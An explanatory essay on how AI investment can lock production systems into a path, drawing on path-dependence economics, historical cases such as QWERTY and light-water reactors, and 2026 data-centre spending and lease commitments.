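# Lock-in from AI Investment in Production: How Early Commitments Fix a Path and What Can Loosen It

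## What does it mean for a production system to be locked in?

A production system is the firms, machines, software, workers, energy supply and rules that together produce goods and services. It is locked in when leaving its present path would cost so much that it stays on that path even when people know of a better one. Economists took up the idea of lock-in in the 1980s to explain why some technologies and institutions outlast the conditions that first made them sensible. Investment in artificial intelligence might lock in a production system because firms and governments are committing money, buildings, power supplies and staff to AI capacity (the installed computing power and models available for productive work) before anyone can know which uses of it will serve people best.

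Some factories have already built AI into their production. At GE Appliances' cooking appliance plant in LaFayette, Georgia, camera systems check the assembly lines for errors, as Hsu reports in *'It can outthink me'* (2026). Rockwell Automation's plant in Singapore uses both older machine learning and newer agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, according to IndustryWeek's *Rockwell's Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026).

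Suppose a maker of ovens rebuilds its plant around one vendor's AI, which inspects parts, sets the pace of the line and orders the steel. The company signs a seven-year contract, buys sensors that work only with this system, and asks forty suppliers to send their delivery data in the vendor's format. Most of the inspectors and production planners leave, and the technicians who replace them know only this system. Three years later, a rival releases a product that would do the work better, or the staff find that the pace of the line is injuring people. How hard it would be to change course is a separate question from how much harm would come from not changing, and knowing the answer to one is little help in answering the other.

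### What holds a firm in place

The money the oven maker has spent on sensors and installation is a sunk cost, because stopping would not recover it. Its switching cost is the money, time or output it would lose by moving to another system. A sensible owner ignores the sunk money, which is gone either way, but still has the equipment, which is cheap to run. If each oven costs $90 to make on the present system and $80 on the rival's, excluding equipment, and buying either set of equipment adds $15 an oven, a new company would choose the rival, at $95 against $105. The oven maker already has its equipment, so it compares $95 for switching with $90 for staying, and stays.

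The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, describe a firm in this position and find it unremarkable, since the old technology is inferior but still more profitable to use. Puffert's encyclopedia article, *Path Dependence*, calls it the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment does. It could end even sooner if the rival's full cost fell to $85, because the oven maker would then do better to scrap working machines. Those machines would be stranded assets, meaning equipment that loses most of its value before the end of its working life.

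The arrangement can last well beyond the life of any machine because its parts wear out at different times. The sensors fail in year five, the contract runs out in year seven, and the suppliers replace their own software on some other schedule. Each new part has to fit the parts that remain, just as new railway wheels have to fit old track. Puffert, following the economic historian Paul David, calls this technical interrelatedness. Staff and procedures can have the same effect. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) compares the codes and channels through which an organisation passes information to highly durable capital equipment. The oven maker's new technicians have learned whom to ask and what the system's warnings mean, and that knowledge will be much less useful once the system is removed.

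A different mechanism affects firms that have not yet chosen a technology. Economists call it increasing returns to adoption, meaning that the more a technology is used, the more attractive it becomes to the next user. The plainest source is scale. Developing a model costs much the same whether ten factories use it or ten thousand, so each extra customer lowers the cost per customer. Another source is learning by doing, since a vendor that has run two hundred plants has seen the faults that occurred in all of them. Buyers also benefit from network effects, where each user gains from the presence of others. The oven maker, for example, saves money when its suppliers already work in the vendor's format.

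Other companies also strengthen lock-in by designing sensors, training courses and repair services for whichever system sells most. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) thought that lock-in most commonly occurs in practice when a technology suits the conditions of its day, users and ancillary machinery adjust to it, and then the conditions change. Expectations can lock in a system almost by themselves. If buyers think one system will prevail, they will choose it for that reason, and Arthur noted that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling "even if founded on very little".

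Some technologies instead get more expensive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where the best dam sites are used first. AI may show both effects, since its software improves with use but its demand for electricity and chips can push up their prices. The net effect has to be measured, and it could differ between a vendor's software and the power plant that supplies it.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

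*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a simple model of how increasing returns lead a whole market into lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a worn-out machine, so none can wait. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order, like a series of coin tosses.

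In the version that Puffert gives, a buyer's favourite is worth 10 when nobody has yet adopted it and the other technology is worth 8. Every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology that he or she chose. Write *a* for the number of past adopters of A and *b* for the number of past adopters of B. To someone who prefers B, technology A is worth 8 + 0.1*a* and B is worth 10 + 0.1*b*. That person will choose A once

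8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which is the same as *a* − *b* > 20.

Leads come in whole numbers, so B loses its own supporters when A is 21 adopters ahead, and A loses its own when B is 21 ahead.

| A's lead over B | Gain from choosing A, for a buyer who prefers A | Gain from choosing A, for a buyer who prefers B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 50% |
| 7 | 2.7 | −1.3 | 67% |
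| 20 | 4.0 | 0 (a tie, so the buyer keeps to B) | 98% |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 50 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 100% |

Until the lead reaches 21 in either direction, each buyer follows their own taste, and the lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. Once it reaches 21, every later buyer takes the leading technology regardless of taste, so the lead can only grow.

The average length of the contest follows from a short calculation. Let T(*d*) be the expected number of further adoptions before lock-in when the lead is *d*. One more adoption takes place, and then the lead is *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal chance, so

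T(*d*) = 1 + ½T(*d* + 1) + ½T(*d* − 1), with T(21) = T(−21) = 0.

The solution is T(*d*) = 21² − *d*², so a contest that starts level lasts 441 adoptions on average. Individual contests vary widely, with roughly one in six ending within 150 adoptions and about one in thirteen lasting more than 1,000.

Chance alone determines which technology wins. Neither is better, the two groups of buyers are equal in size, and even an observer who knew every buyer's preferences could give each technology only an even chance. A lead of seven adoptions, which luck can easily produce, raises the leader's odds to two to one. Market shares also give little warning of lock-in. If it comes at the 441st adoption, the leader has 231 adoptions against 210, or 52 per cent against 48, yet the trailing technology will make no more sales.

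The threshold depends on how strong people's preferences are compared with the returns to adoption. If each adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 would be enough, and reaching it would take 121 adoptions on average, a little over a quarter as many. Undoing the result gets more expensive with each sale. At a lead of 21, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would win back a supporter of B. At a lead of 50, it would take more than 3. This is why Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies, which change prices a little, do little to shift a market of this kind once it has tipped.

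With constant returns, buyers always follow their own taste, and the two technologies drift towards equal shares. Diminishing returns have the same result, because whichever technology gets ahead becomes less attractive and the other catches up. Only increasing returns can give an early accident a lasting effect, and even then they may not if the benefits of adoption level off before either technology has a decisive lead.

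The model illustrates path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines the term more exactly, calling a random process path dependent if its own history changes the odds of its long-run outcomes. Lock-in is the strongest form of path dependence. In David's account, it begins when a system enters a region that it cannot leave without an outside force or shock. Such a region surrounds a stable equilibrium, a condition to which the system returns after a small disturbance.

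Buyers in Arthur's model never pay a switching cost, because each one chooses once, taking the best option available at the time, and keeps the machine. The market becomes locked in through the choices of newcomers. The oven maker, by contrast, is locked in by its own past purchases, and if its vendor is also the market leader, both mechanisms apply. A remedy for one may not help with the other. Cheap data transfer would help the oven maker leave its vendor, but it would not give a firm a better alternative if all the suppliers and repair services had already settled on the same vendor.

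Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and what a buyer gets does not depend on what later buyers do. Most AI systems do have owners, though, and their customers can often wait a year before buying. So the model shows that lock-in by chance can happen among perfectly rational buyers, but establishing how often it happens requires evidence.

### Three degrees of path dependence

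In the contest between A and B, the total was the same whichever one won. Arthur built another example to show that a market can settle on the worse option. All buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more valuable to the next buyer, and B never gets a user. Yet B would be worth more than A at any equal number of adoptions above 30. A hundred buyers who all chose B would receive 1,885 in total, compared with the 1,495 they receive from A. Chance plays no part, because the result is the same whatever order the buyers arrive in.

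Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that real markets would behave this way. An owner of B who saw its potential could sell it below cost to early users and recover the money from later ones. That owner would also have more future gains to draw on than the owner of A. Buyers who understood the pattern might hold back or coordinate with one another. This objection is stronger for AI, which has owners, than for technologies that nobody owns. But it assumes that somebody knows the payoffs. Puffert replies that the cases studied in work on path dependence typically involve poor foresight, and the owner of B cannot easily raise money against a payoff that no one can yet see. Much of the disagreement is about how well the people involved can forecast, and AI changes so fast that there is little reason to assume they forecast well.

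Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is a plant's power system. It may determine how the plant works for decades, but the people who chose it took those effects into account. The oven maker would be in this position if it had chosen between two equally good AI systems knowing how long it would be tied to its choice.

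In second-degree path dependence, a company regrets its choice only in hindsight. For example, four years after the oven maker signs, someone releases a system that no buyer could have foreseen, and the company wishes it had waited.

The third degree covers cases where people took a worse path even though a better one was known and within reach at the time, at a cost below its benefits. For example, the oven maker and most of its forty suppliers might prefer a rival data format but adopt the vendor's because each believes the others want it, and nobody asks. It also covers cases where everyone would gain by switching today, even after paying every cost of the switch, but no one does.

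Lock-in is evidence of a correctable mistake only when people knew of a better, affordable alternative at the time they chose. In that case, another way of deciding, such as a meeting of the suppliers, could have led to a better result. Where an early choice does no harm, there is nothing to correct. Where the better path came to light only later, the loss is real, but the same people with the same information would make the same choice again, so the loss is not evidence that they or the market decided badly.

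The test is hard to meet. Its costs include the cost of getting everyone to agree, and if that exceeds the gain, Liebowitz and Margolis count staying put as efficient. They report that nobody has yet documented a convincing case of market activity sustaining an error that people could have remedied. David thinks the definition makes this nearly inevitable. If everyone would gain from leaving after all costs, rational people will mostly have left already, so such situations will be "as scarce as hens' teeth". He also points out that the cost of escape comes partly from the earlier choice, and that some of it may have been avoidable before anyone chose. Even if private bargaining fails, a public authority might be able to organise the move, although that too might cost more than it is worth.

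The three degrees are a fair standard for judging a past decision, but they are less help with one still being made, as is the case for much AI investment. An oven maker that has not yet signed can ask for a shorter contract, or pay to find out more first. Such steps can partly protect it against a regret that would count as mere hindsight four years from now. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, when more is known, option value.

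### Lock-in and harm

The three degrees also leave out much of what people mean by harm. Liebowitz and Margolis say in a footnote that they judge efficiency by the Hicks-Kaldor standard, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if no one compensates the losers. By that standard, the oven maker's system could be efficient while it injures the people on the line, provided that the owners and customers gain enough. Arthur's model has a similar limit because its payoffs go only to those who adopt the technology. It includes no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision, so the sum of its payoffs is narrower than human welfare, or how well people's lives go.

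A good arrangement can be locked in. Arthur's example is the side of the road on which a country drives. No driver would gain by switching sides alone, a small payment to individuals would not change that, and hardly anyone is worse off for the arrangement. David points out more generally that a system may become locked in to the best available outcome, one as good as any other, or one that everybody would rather have avoided. So the difficulty of leaving an arrangement is not evidence that it is harmful.

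A bad arrangement can also be easy to leave. Suppose the oven maker rents its shift-planning software by the month, and the software gives people night shifts straight after day shifts. A manager could cancel it on Friday, but may keep it because managers don't work those shifts. This looks like lock-in to the workers, even though leaving would cost almost nothing. They have no say in the decision, so lowering the switching cost further would not help them.

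Some of the harm may be hard to recognise. As a bad system gets worse, people tend to patch it and work around it. David observes that we usually count this spending as productive investment, although part of it is the deferred cost of an earlier decision. If the oven maker hires twenty people to check the output of its inspection software, its accounts will show twenty new jobs and a quality programme, but not that part of the expense comes from having chosen that software.

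One test of whether a commitment to AI in production locks a firm in is how much money, time and output it would lose by leaving, and how hard it would be to get others to move at the same moment. The oven maker would have to pay out the rest of its contract, buy new sensors, retrain, accept some weeks of slow production and get forty suppliers to change their software. Much of this burden shrinks as the contract runs down and the equipment ages, so its size depends heavily on when the firm leaves.

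The other test is who is worse off if nobody leaves the system, and compared with what. The comparison should be with a realistic alternative, including its cost, rather than with a perfect factory. If the alternative is merely cheaper, staying hurts the company's owners and perhaps its customers, who pay a few dollars more for an oven. If the pace of the line is injuring people, staying hurts the workers, who did not sign the contract and cannot end it.

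## How has lock-in happened before, and how did it end?

### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers in the 1950s could also choose designs that used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, or designs cooled by gas. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, the gas-cooled designs seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and paid heavily to develop it for submarines.

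A submarine needs a compact reactor, and a navy worries less about the price of electricity than a power company does. Westinghouse built the light-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, launched in 1954, and then one for the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. When power companies began ordering many reactors in the 1960s, Westinghouse and General Electric had years of experience with light water. They sold several early plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost, and those sales brought them more experience. Buyers elsewhere then had to choose between a design with an operating record and designs with little or none. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water in 1969, while Canada kept using heavy water.

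In Arthur's model, chance puts one technology ahead, but in this case a single large customer did so with public money, and its needs differed from those of later buyers.

The evidence that light-water reactors became hard to displace is much stronger than the evidence that the world lost much by adopting them. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer, and Cowan also considered light water the inferior technology. But nobody developed the alternatives on the same scale, so any comparison sets a mature design with well-known faults against estimates of what the others might have become.

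### Petrol and electric cars

American firms made about 4,200 cars in 1900, and fewer than a quarter of them ran on petrol. The rest were steam or electric. Petrol cars went further and took minutes to refuel, and after Ford brought out the Model T in 1908 they also became much cheaper. Most people outside the cities had nowhere to charge an electric car, but a general store could sell them petrol by the can.

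Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* (2021), concluded from data on American car models that the slow spread of electricity supply was the main reason petrol cars prevailed over electric ones. They estimated that a grid built 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars. This is a statistical estimate of a history that never happened, so it should carry only moderate weight. It does fit the timing, though. By the time power lines had reached most homes, mass production had cut the price of petrol cars, and filling stations and repair shops had opened to serve them.

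People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, as Gans points out, yet large numbers of drivers began to switch only recently. Lock-in explains part of the delay. Price explains another part, because electric cars with the range most drivers wanted were very expensive until lithium-ion batteries became cheap. Pollution is also an externality, so a driver who bought a cleaner car would have paid the whole cost for a small share of the benefit. In 2024, electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide. By then, governments had subsidised them heavily, and makers of phones and laptops had paid for much of the early work on the batteries.

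### Pest control and fossil energy

In *Sprayed to Death* (1996), Cowan and another economist, Philip Gunby, studied how one farmer's choice of pest control directly limits what the neighbours can do. They compared chemical spraying with integrated pest management, in which farmers rely largely on predatory insects to eat the harmful ones and spray as little as they can. If one farmer in a valley stops spraying while everyone else continues, chemicals drift over from the next field and kill the predators, leaving that farmer with neither protection. If the whole valley changes at once, the predators can move freely between fields and every farm gains.

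Farmers can be locked into spraying even if none of them has spent much on equipment, because all the neighbours would have to change in the same season. This gets harder as the number of farms grows. The oven maker's forty suppliers have the same problem with their data format. The pattern has sometimes broken when the chemicals failed, because insects became resistant or a new pest arrived. Farmers then had much less to lose by trying something else.

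Gregory Unruh, in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), applied these ideas to a whole energy system, arguing that equipment, firms and rules sustain one another. A larger network of power stations makes electricity cheaper, so people buy more appliances and use more power. Regulators respond to the rising demand by approving new stations and letting the companies earn a return on them. Lenders and engineers get used to a technology that has paid off before, and households form habits that depend on cheap fuel, such as long commutes by car. Governments that stepped in to make supply safe or universal end up with agencies whose job is to run the existing system.

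In 2010, Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated that the power stations, vehicles and factories then in existence would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the following 50 years if people used them to the end of their normal lives and built no more. Those emissions would have meant warming of about 1.3 degrees above pre-industrial levels. They concluded that the more dangerous emissions would come from equipment that nobody had yet built. The existing machines were therefore a smaller part of the problem than whatever kept people ordering more of them, which Unruh's firms and rules help to explain.

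Not every obstacle to cleaner energy is lock-in, however. In a 2008 report, Marilyn Brown and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed cost as a barrier, alongside financial, legal and patent problems. If the alternative costs more, a company that stays with coal may not be trapped. Yet increasing returns affect that cost too. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023 as production grew, so a price comparison from 2008 partly reflected how little solar power anyone had bought by then.

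### The dispute over the keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous case of lock-in and the most disputed. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with the typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was developing in 1867. Its metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. The machine cost $125 and nearly bankrupted the venture. At the start of the 1880s, the United States can't have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival typewriters did away with the typebars, and some had an "Ideal" keyboard with DHIATENSOR in one row, ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

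In David's account, touch typing settled the contest between keyboard layouts. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Employers bought machines that trained typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Meanwhile, it was getting cheaper to change a machine's keys and more expensive to retrain a typist. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

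David compared the typists' choices to draws from an urn of coloured balls, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. In the simplest version, which starts with one red ball and one black, the share of red eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Early draws strongly affect the outcome, but both colours usually survive. One colour takes over only if a lead makes it more likely to be drawn than its share of the balls would imply, and David thought the link between typists and machines was strong enough for that.

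David needed separate evidence to show that QWERTY is a bad keyboard. He relied on the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, and on US Navy experiments in the 1940s. The experiments indicated that a typist retrained on Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of the retraining within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) went back to the typing records and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In the Navy's experiments, the two groups of typists were not comparable. The experimenters also measured the Dvorak group on its first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY group's first four days and last four, which understates that group's progress. Dvorak, then the Navy's leading time-and-motion specialist, stood to gain from the patent and reportedly ran the experiments. A more careful 1956 study for the General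 Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster. Typists retrained on Dvorak for that study needed roughly 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed.

How much those 100 hours matter depends on the size of the gain. If Dvorak's layout were 20 per cent faster, the low end of a claim in an Apple advertisement that David quotes, someone who types for 1,000 hours a year would recover the time in about seven months. At 5 per cent it would take about two years, and at 2 per cent about five. Even with a 5 per cent gain, an employer might reasonably refuse to pay for the training because, as David noted, a typist can take the skill to another job.

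The typing evidence can't support a claim of large losses. Dvorak may have a small advantage, but the tests are too few and too poor to measure it. Computers have also removed almost all the hardware cost of switching, since users can change the layout in their settings, yet few have done so. That would be odd if the gain were large, although having to type on other people's keyboards may also discourage switching. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, go further and argue that the layout was efficient and deliberately designed, not an accident. Even if they are right about its origin, typists may have kept it for the reasons David gave.

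The keyboard became a stock example long before anyone had settled these points. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) describes a Harvard Law Review article that used it to support the idea that pure luck decides who wins and loses. The whole historical literature has a selection problem, because economists mostly picked these cases for looking like lock-in. Markets in which a better product displaced an early leader attract fewer studies, and nobody has drawn a random sample of technologies and counted how many were locked in. The cases are good evidence of how lock-in can come about, but not of how common it is.

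### Platform choice in the laboratory

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether markets get stuck on a worse platform in an experiment with 80 participants, divided into groups of four. Each market ran for 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods, and after that participants could choose between two. One platform was better for everyone if all four chose it. Hossain and Morgan ran 60 of these markets over four sessions and reported that "the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009).

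None of the 60 groups stayed on the worse platform. When the better platform had the higher access fee, it gained users more slowly but still had 90 per cent of them after four periods, according to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010). Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck on a worse platform existed more in theory than in real markets.

The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that their game did not really have increasing returns in David's sense. The payoffs, reprinted in Heggedal and Helland's *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), support this. Each group has two traders of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. Traders earn more when the other type is present and less when they have a rival of their own type. In one version, all four earn 7 points each on the worse platform, after fees, and 9 each on the better one. A trader who moves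 to the better platform alone gets 1, but a buyer and a seller who move together get 7 each, the same as before. The other version has the same feature. A new keyboard might also do as well as the old one if it started with half the world's typists and half its machines, but new technologies rarely start with so large a share.

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students in six sessions. With the original payoffs, they got much the same result. They then changed one number, nearly doubling what a trader earned on the worse platform when both traders of the other type were there and no rival was. This made a large difference, although standard theory predicts that it should make none, since the rival will want to come too and the position can't last. In the last ten periods of the final round, the members of 11 of the 15 groups never all chose the better platform,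 and no group managed it more than three times.

These groups did not settle on the worse platform either. In the final round, 27 per cent of participants changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say this was not a QWERTY outcome. But they found that a head start for the worse platform lowered the chance of a participant choosing the better one by about 10 percentage points, an effect Hossain and Morgan had not seen.

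Larger groups can get stuck. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, worked with 1,020 participants in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. Everyone began by earning more from choosing blue than green, and paid a penalty if their partner for that period chose the other colour. The penalty was larger when more of the group disagreed with them. Over time each person's reward switched to favour green, until everybody would have gained from a general change. If *b* is the benefit of the preferred colour and *p* the largest penalty, the share of the group that has to move before the rest have reason to follow is

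0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

This threshold is 43 per cent when the benefit is about a seventh of the penalty, and 30 per cent when the benefit is two-fifths of the penalty. The model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35 per cent and stay put if it was higher, and this was correct for 96 per cent of the groups. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* uses the six groups with the 43 per cent threshold to illustrate "conformity traps". When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and so kept a colour that most of them no longer wanted.

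So whether a group stays on a worse option depends heavily on how much the first people to leave could lose. All these games lack most of what keeps a real factory from switching. Participants can read the payoffs from a table, and they own no machines and have signed no contracts. In Hossain and Morgan's game, changing platform costs nothing beyond the access fee. Ballard and Boosey's *Dynamic coordination with switching costs* does add a switching cost, but for only two players, and its model predicts less switching as that cost rises. An hour-long game is also too short for suppliers, training courses or regulations to develop around the leading option. But the owner of the better platform can't cut prices or advertise in these games, which might speed up switching in a real market.

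### Leaving leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels

Two harmful technologies, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), have largely disappeared. Leaded petrol stopped engines from knocking but released lead that damages children's brains. CFCs were used as refrigerants and destroy the ozone layer. Gans recounts that in both cases governments decided the harm outweighed the benefit and pushed producers towards alternatives that cost more at the time. The rules also prompted research that improved those alternatives.

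| | Leaded petrol | CFC refrigerants | Fossil energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Unleaded petrol, already known but dearer to refine | Partly ready in 1987; research sped up under the rules | Good for electricity and cars, weaker for steel, cement and aviation |
| Who had to change | A few makers of lead additive, and the refineries | A small group of chemical firms, then makers of refrigerators and air conditioners | Thousands of firms, most households and several governments that live on fuel revenue |
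| Who paid | Mostly drivers, a cent or two a gallon in the US | Buyers of appliances, with a fund from richer countries to help poorer ones | Still in dispute among taxpayers, customers, owners and workers |
| Time taken | US: 1973 to 1996; worldwide: until 2021 | Treaty in 1987; production ended in richer countries by 1996 and in most others by 2010 | More than 30 years since the 1992 climate treaty, and unfinished |

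The substitutes for lead and CFCs fitted into the system people already had. Drivers kept their roads and filling stations, and most kept their cars until they wore out. Refiners could sell unleaded petrol as easily as leaded, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell the replacements. A coal company has no such product, and an early end to coal would leave it with stranded assets. The makers of lead additive were in a similar position, and fought the American rules in court and kept selling it abroad for decades.

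Even these easier exits took a long time. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, but richer countries kept making them for another 22 years and most others for another 36. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them as well.

Leaded petrol may never have been strongly locked in. Refiners knew how to do without lead, and the extra cost was small. They kept using it because neither they nor their customers bore most of the harm, much as the managers in the earlier example kept a shift planner that ruined other people's sleep. The phase-out is therefore good evidence that public rules can end a harm that buyers and sellers ignore, but weaker evidence that rules can change a system in which equipment, firms and habits depend on one another. Fossil fuels are the better test of that, and they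 still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

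## How long do data centres, chips and power plants bind their owners?

Fossil fuels have been hard to give up partly because power stations last for decades. The equipment behind AI is much newer, and companies have signed contracts for far more of it than they have built. How hard it would be to change course depends on whether they have spent the money, owe it under a contract, or have only said they will spend it.

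### Money spent, owed and announced

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent just over $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Not all of this went on AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion included spending on warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion.

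| | Capital spending, July to September 2026 | Leases signed but not begun | Purchase commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $164.9bn | $159.6bn for property and equipment; $94.8bn for energy, digital content and software |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $130.5bn | $924.4bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $329.1bn (June) | No total published |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $355.7bn | $454.5bn |

The lease column covers buildings that a company has agreed to rent but that the landlord has not yet handed over. No rent is due until then, so the leases appear only in a footnote to the accounts. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, calculates from company filings that the total for five companies, including Oracle, is about $1.3 trillion. Meta's share nearly doubled in six months from $182.9 billion, the figure in its March filing, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). These totals add up decades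 of rent without discounting later payments. At 6 per cent interest, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 31 cents now.

The purchase commitments are promises to buy chips, power and cloud services. Adding them together would be a mistake because the companies count them differently. According to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), Alphabet reports the most it might have to pay when the amount can vary, while Meta and Amazon report the least. Alphabet also includes ordinary open orders, while Amazon leaves out orders it can generally cancel. The due dates matter as much as the totals. Meta has to pay about $167 billion by the end of 2027 and $287 billion after that.

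Companies increasingly need outside money to keep this up. Over the year to September, the four had $62 billion left from their operations after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's capital spending came to 121 per cent of its operating cash flow in the latest quarter, and it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Arete Research expected capital spending to absorb nearly all the operating cash flow of the largest cloud companies in 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). Alphabet will have to repay its bonds whatever happens to its data centres, but it can use its income from search advertising to do so.

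Announced plans bind companies much less. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, but they can revise these figures at any time. Plans for buildings can change too. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy counts 300 gigawatts (GW) of US data-centre capacity announced for 2027 to 2030 and expects developers to complete 121 GW. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

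Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW of data centre capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is under construction. They expect another 62.2 GW across the country in 2028, but builders have not started most of it.

### Why short-lived chips can bind for decades

| | How long it lasts or binds |
|---|---|
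| Servers, including AI chips | Six years in Alphabet's accounts |
| Server halls | 7 to 40 years in Alphabet's accounts; 25 in Microsoft's |
| Grid connections | Four to seven years to obtain; lines and transformers commonly last 40 years |
| Gas turbines | Commonly 25 to 30 years in a large power station; owners can move small units |
| Supply contracts for chips and other equipment | Alphabet's run to 2032 |
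| Power contracts | Alphabet's run for 3 to 26 years; Meta's clean-energy contracts for 9 to 25 |
| Data-centre leases | Alphabet's run for 1 to 26 years; Meta's for up to 30, and some won't start until 2036 |

The lifetimes in company accounts are estimates, and changing them can alter reported capital spending. In mid-2026, Microsoft raised its estimate for data centres from 15 years to 25. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life counts as capital spending, much like a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's leases now count as ordinary rent. As the news site BTW Media explains, this lowered the company's expected capital spending for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion, with no change in what it planned to build.

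Most of the money goes on equipment that quickly wears out or becomes outdated. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's latest quarterly spending was on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in July that this lets the company adjust the pace of investment if demand slows, according to a summary in Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That is true of the chips, but a company that has leased a hall for 25 years will have to decide about four times whether to fill it with new chips, and the lease affects each decision.

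Suppose that a unit of computing from a new data centre costs $100, with $60 for servers, $15 for electricity and $25 for the hall and its power connection. After six years the servers are worn out, but the operator still owes the $25. It will buy new servers if customers will pay more than $75, while a company without a hall needs $100. At a price of $85, operators would keep replacing the servers in existing data centres, but nobody would build a new one. Each new set of chips may still have years of use left when the lease ends, much like the oven maker's sensors and contract, which ran out at different times.

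This advantage can disappear if the hall no longer suits the equipment. BTW Media points out that Meta has to match buildings it contracted for years ago with servers that draw more power and give off more heat. If refitting the hall cost more than $25 a unit, the operator would do better to leave it empty. A hall also commits its owner to computing in general, rather than to a particular AI model or way of making ovens, so it could outlast several changes in how factories use AI.

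### Off-grid gas power

A large data centre can wait four to seven years for a connection to the US grid. Some companies build their own generators instead, and almost all of these burn gas. In *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026), the economist Meredith Fowlie reports that about 2 GW of off-grid generation was powering US data centres in October 2026, and that companies had announced or planned another 90 GW.

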